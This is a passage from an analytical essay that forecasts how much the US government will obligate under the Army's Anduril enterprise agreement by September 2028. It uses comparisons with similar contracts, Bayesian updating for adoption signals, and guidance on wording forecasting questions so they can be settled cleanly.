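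Two later awards may also fall under the new agreement. *Anduril wins $65m US Army contract to build TITAN hardware* (Singsit, 2026) reports a delivery order for hardware and shelters for the Army's mobile intelligence stations. A delivery order needs a parent contract, and the new agreement is an obvious candidate. Some headlines gave a larger sum. DefenseScoop's *Army’s TITAN platform moving into production phase with $192M delivery award* (2026) combined Anduril's order with Palantir's, so about $127 million of the $192 million is Palantir's.

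The other award is October's contract to extend the Army's new command network to I Corps, worth up to $1.8 billion with a $162.8 million base period. Whether it counts is debatable. According to HigherGov's summary of the Army's justification, the agreement is intended as the main vehicle for "all current and future requirements" for Anduril's commercial products, and the network runs on one of them.

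But Lawrence reports that the Army chose Anduril in June after Anduril and Lockheed Martin had spent nearly a year developing rival versions. A contract that follows a prototype competition could be a production OTA, which would not count towards the agreement. The Palantir agreement also caps single orders at $1 billion, and if Anduril's has the same rule, a $1.8 billion award wouldn't fit in one order. Anduril's record lists no such limit, so this is only weak evidence that the award falls outside the agreement.

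If both awards count, the total so far is about $317 million, and the same pace gives $1.1 billion by the deadline. The forecaster can soon check whether they count, because each award's public record will show the parent contract's number. Defence data is published after a 90-day delay, so the record for the intelligence stations should already be public, and the I Corps record should appear by early January 2027.

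Since March, agencies have also placed at least $94.8 million of orders with Anduril under older contracts: the $85.8 million special operations order and a $9.0 million order from Customs and Border Protection for border towers and software. That is slightly more than the two confirmed orders under the new agreement, so the agreement's role as the main vehicle is still mostly a plan.

### Comparing similar contracts

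Reference-class forecasting starts from how similar cases turned out, before considering the details of the case at hand. The Army's headset contract (IVAS) used 6% of its ceiling, and the military cloud contract (JWCC) had used 43% of its ceiling by September 2025. Those shares of $20 billion are $1.3 billion and $8.7 billion.

The range is wide, and both ends are probably too high because the Anduril agreement will be less far along. It will be 25.5% of the way through its term at the deadline, whereas IVAS was 40% through and JWCC 57%. Scaling each share down in proportion lowers the results to $0.8 billion and $3.9 billion. JWCC's figures from June 2024, 15 months earlier, would have given $1.3 billion.

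Two famous contracts also can't show how often each outcome occurs, and a forecaster who picked two others could get a very different range.

The share of a ceiling that gets obligated also doesn't transfer well between contracts of different sizes. According to HigherGov, the Space Force has obligated $46.7 million under a seven-year Anduril contract from 2024 with a ceiling of $99.7 million, or 47% in less than a third of the term. Applying that rate to the Army agreement would give more than $9 billion, but the rate is high mostly because officials set the smaller ceiling much closer to the orders they expected.

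The Palantir agreement is the closest comparison. The Army signed it eight months before Anduril's, with the same structure and for the same reason. The suppliers were also similar in size. Palantir was earning about $1.8 billion a year from the US government in mid-2025. Robotics Press' *Anduril*, citing Washington Technology, puts Anduril's 2025 revenue from all customers at $2.2 billion, double its 2024 revenue.

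For this comparison, the pace in dollars is safer than the share of the ceiling. Agencies obligated about $525 million to Palantir in the first eight months. At that pace, the total would reach $2.1 billion by the equivalent of the Anduril deadline. But about half of the $525 million came from one order for the Maven targeting system, which Voidly lists at $270.1 million. Without that order, the projection falls to $1.0 billion.

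| Method | Obligated by September 30, 2028 |
|---|---|
| Two confirmed orders, same pace | $0.3 billion |
| The same, plus the two possible awards | $1.1 billion |
| IVAS share, adjusted for time | $0.8 billion |
| JWCC share in June 2024, adjusted for time | $1.3 billion |
| JWCC share in September 2025, adjusted for time | $3.9 billion |
| Palantir agreement, same pace in dollars | $2.1 billion |
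| Palantir agreement without the Maven order | $1.0 billion |

### Purchases that moved over

Spending that moves from an older contract counts in full, because the question is about obligations under this agreement. The forecaster should subtract it only when estimating how much demand has grown.

Much of the spending under Palantir's new agreement appears to have moved from older contracts. The Army's previous contract for Vantage, its data platform, had $103.4 million obligated and ended on December 15, 2025, according to Voidly. Four days earlier, the Army placed an order for Vantage under the new agreement, and Voidly lists $68.9 million obligated under that order. The Maven order ends in May 2029, the same month as the separate Maven contract. The Vantage and Maven orders account for $339 million, or 65% of the $525 million. Both are for software the department was already using, although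 some of the Maven money probably pays for growth.

If between one third and two thirds of the $1.1 billion obligated under Anduril's agreement also replaces old orders, about $0.4 billion to $0.7 billion would be new spending. The replacement share could be lower, because the counter-drone order and the I Corps network both look like expansions.

### Budget and revenue checks

No single budget line limits the agreement because, according to HigherGov's summary of the justification, any federal agency can place orders and use operations, research or procurement money. A forecaster can still look for the budget lines most likely to fund orders, such as those for the Army's command network and the counter-drone task force.

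The current budget suggests caution about the next year, because agencies are operating under a stopgap law and Congress will probably not pass the one-off package. That package included counter-drone money that could have paid for large Anduril orders. The 2028 budget request will show whether the Army plans to extend the network beyond the first corps.

Anduril's revenue gives a rougher upper limit. To reach $8.7 billion by the deadline, agencies would have to obligate more than $4.5 billion a year from now on, twice what the company earned from all customers in 2025. Anduril is growing quickly, so that isn't impossible, but nearly all of its government business would have to go through one agreement. Reaching $1.1 billion would take roughly $0.4 billion to $0.6 billion a year, or about a quarter of its 2025 revenue.

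### The forecast

A reasonable median is $1.1 billion, or 5.5% of the ceiling, with an 80% range of $350 million to $3.5 billion. Spreading the ceiling evenly over ten years would give $5.1 billion by the deadline, which is above the range.

The I Corps contract affects the forecast most. If its base period lasts one year and the rest of the $1.8 billion is spread evenly over four option years (both are assumptions), the Army could obligate about $570 million by the deadline. The second option would begin a few days after the September 30, 2028 deadline, so its $409 million would not count. The median should rise to about $1.5 billion if the January record shows that the contract is under the agreement, and fall to about $0.7 billion if it shows that it isn't.

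The agreement could also shrink. In its notice of intent, reposted by BidNet Direct, the Army promised to reassess the merger of contracts every 18 to 24 months. The first reassessment should come between September 2027 and March 2028, before the deadline. If the Army decided to stop using the agreement, new orders would slow but most of the earlier obligations would remain, so the forecast would fall, but not close to zero.

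### How far each signal should move an adoption forecast

An obligation forecast doesn't directly predict whether people will use the product, so that needs a second forecast. Bayes' rule shows how much each kind of news should change this second forecast. The odds after the news equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio. That ratio is the chance of seeing the news if the prediction is true, divided by the chance of seeing it if the prediction is false.

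A forecaster wants to estimate the probability that at least 2,000 of the invented agency's 10,000 staff will be using its AI system every week two years from now. The forecaster starts at 20%, or odds of 0.25. All the probabilities in this table are illustrative.

| News | Chance if the prediction is true | Chance if it is false | Likelihood ratio | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A contract with a large ceiling | 80% | 60% | 1.3 | 25% |
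| A first large order | 60% | 30% | 2 | 33% |
| A repeat order | 45% | 9% | 5 | 56% |
| Officials report 2,000 "users", undefined | 60% | 30% | 2 | 33% |
| Officials report 2,000 weekly users | 40% | 4% | 10 | 71% |

The repeat order raises the odds from 0.25 to 1.25, which is a probability of 56% (1.25 / 2.25). The ceiling hardly changes the forecast because agencies sign contracts with large ceilings for products that fail as well as for those that succeed. The undefined user count is no stronger evidence than a first order, since it may only count accounts. A count of weekly users is much harder to reach without real use, although staff might try the system for a few weeks and then stop.

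A repeat order follows a first order, which follows a contract, so the 56% already accounts for all three. Multiplying the first three ratios together would count the earlier events more than once and give 77%, which is too high. A forecaster who follows the purchase as it happens would move from 20% to 25% after the contract, to 33% after the first order, and to 56% after the repeat order. If the first order runs out and no repeat follows, the forecast falls from 33% to 15% on the same numbers.

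A weekly user count is more independent of the purchase records, so it can add evidence to them. If the repeat order and the count were fully independent, the forecast would reach 93%. They probably aren't, because officials who want to show progress may both place another order and publish flattering numbers. The forecast should therefore fall between 71% and 93%.

The results depend most on the probabilities in the column for predictions that turn out to be false, which a forecaster can estimate by counting past contracts. If 30% of little-used systems had received a repeat order instead of 9%, the likelihood ratio would fall from 5 to 1.5, and a repeat order would be barely better evidence than a ceiling.

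For Anduril, the ceiling announced in March was weak evidence of use, and the counter-drone order a few days later was somewhat stronger. The I Corps contract is more like a repeat order, because two divisions had experimented with the network over the previous year. Lawrence also reports that III Armored Corps began receiving the network's basic layers in September and was the first unit to drop an older network for it. Senior leaders called the Army's desert test in July a success, but soldiers had to cool the hardware with T-shirts soaked in ice water, and a new set of drones wasn't connected to the network. The number of units that have given up their old network would probably be the best measure of adoption here, and it doesn't depend on which contract pays for the new one.

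### Questions that don't settle on a headline

On forecasting platforms, people assign probabilities to questions that someone later settles against a stated source. A question about a government contract is a poor one if its wording doesn't specify which figure counts, because forecasters then have to predict which figure that person will choose. For example, a hypothetical question might ask, "Will the Army award Anduril at least $1 billion in new work in 2026?" The person settling it could answer yes because of the $20 billion announcement, yes because of the $1.8 billion headline in October, or no because the Army's firm purchases were far smaller.

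This version is longer but leaves much less to judgment:

> What will be the sum of action obligations on SAM.gov, or its official successor, for contract W9128Z-26-D-A001 and every order any agency places under it? The total includes only actions signed on or before September 30, 2028, as the records stand on January 31, 2029. Deobligations reduce the total. Orders under a replacement contract do not count. If the Army cancels the agreement, the answer is still the recorded total.

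Most of the question's wording is there to prevent specific errors in the figure. It gives the contract number because a search by company could credit Anduril with the $1.39 billion headset agreement it took over from Microsoft, which is more than the median forecast for the whole question. It allows for a successor to SAM.gov because GSA expects to retire the database behind the site in fiscal year 2029, which begins the day after the deadline.

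The gap between the two dates allows for the reporting delay. An order signed on September 30, 2028 should become public around December 29, and another month leaves time for corrections. A question settled on the last day of the fiscal year would miss nearly every defence order signed from July onwards, including those from the September rush to commit expiring money.

The Palantir agreement shows that rush, though it is easy to overestimate. Eight of the 20 orders that Federal Compass lists are from September 2025, but they came to only $39 million, less than a tenth of the total. A single order in November was worth $252.5 million, and another seven orders came in December. For a young contract, one large order can matter more than the season, so a forecaster shouldn't multiply September's pace by 12. The period before the Anduril deadline includes three fiscal year-ends in about two and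 a half years, which probably makes the total a little higher than it would be with an August deadline.

Question writers need to decide in advance how to settle a question if its contract is cancelled. Settling on the recorded total is better than annulling the question, because annulled questions drop out of a forecaster's record. Most of them would concern failed contracts, so someone who always predicted high spending would look more accurate than they were. Using the recorded total also handles partial cancellations, like the Army's decision to stop buying headsets, without anyone having to decide whether the programme is really over.

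For a yes-or-no question, the threshold should be near the middle of the plausible range. It is not worth asking whether obligations will pass $20 billion by 2028, because nearly everyone will say no. Three questions, with thresholds of $350 million, $1.1 billion and $3.5 billion, would test the whole forecast. Someone who believes the median and range above should put the chances of passing these thresholds at about 90%, 50% and 10%.

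Unlike contract questions, questions about use may depend on a number that officials never publish. A question could ask how many people used a system in at least three of the last four weeks, according to an official statement that defines the count. If no such statement appears, annulling the question again removes mostly the disappointing cases, because officials are more likely to publish a high figure than a low one. A forecaster can reduce this bias by asking a separate question about whether the department will publish a defined count, and by treating continued silence as mild evidence that use is low.
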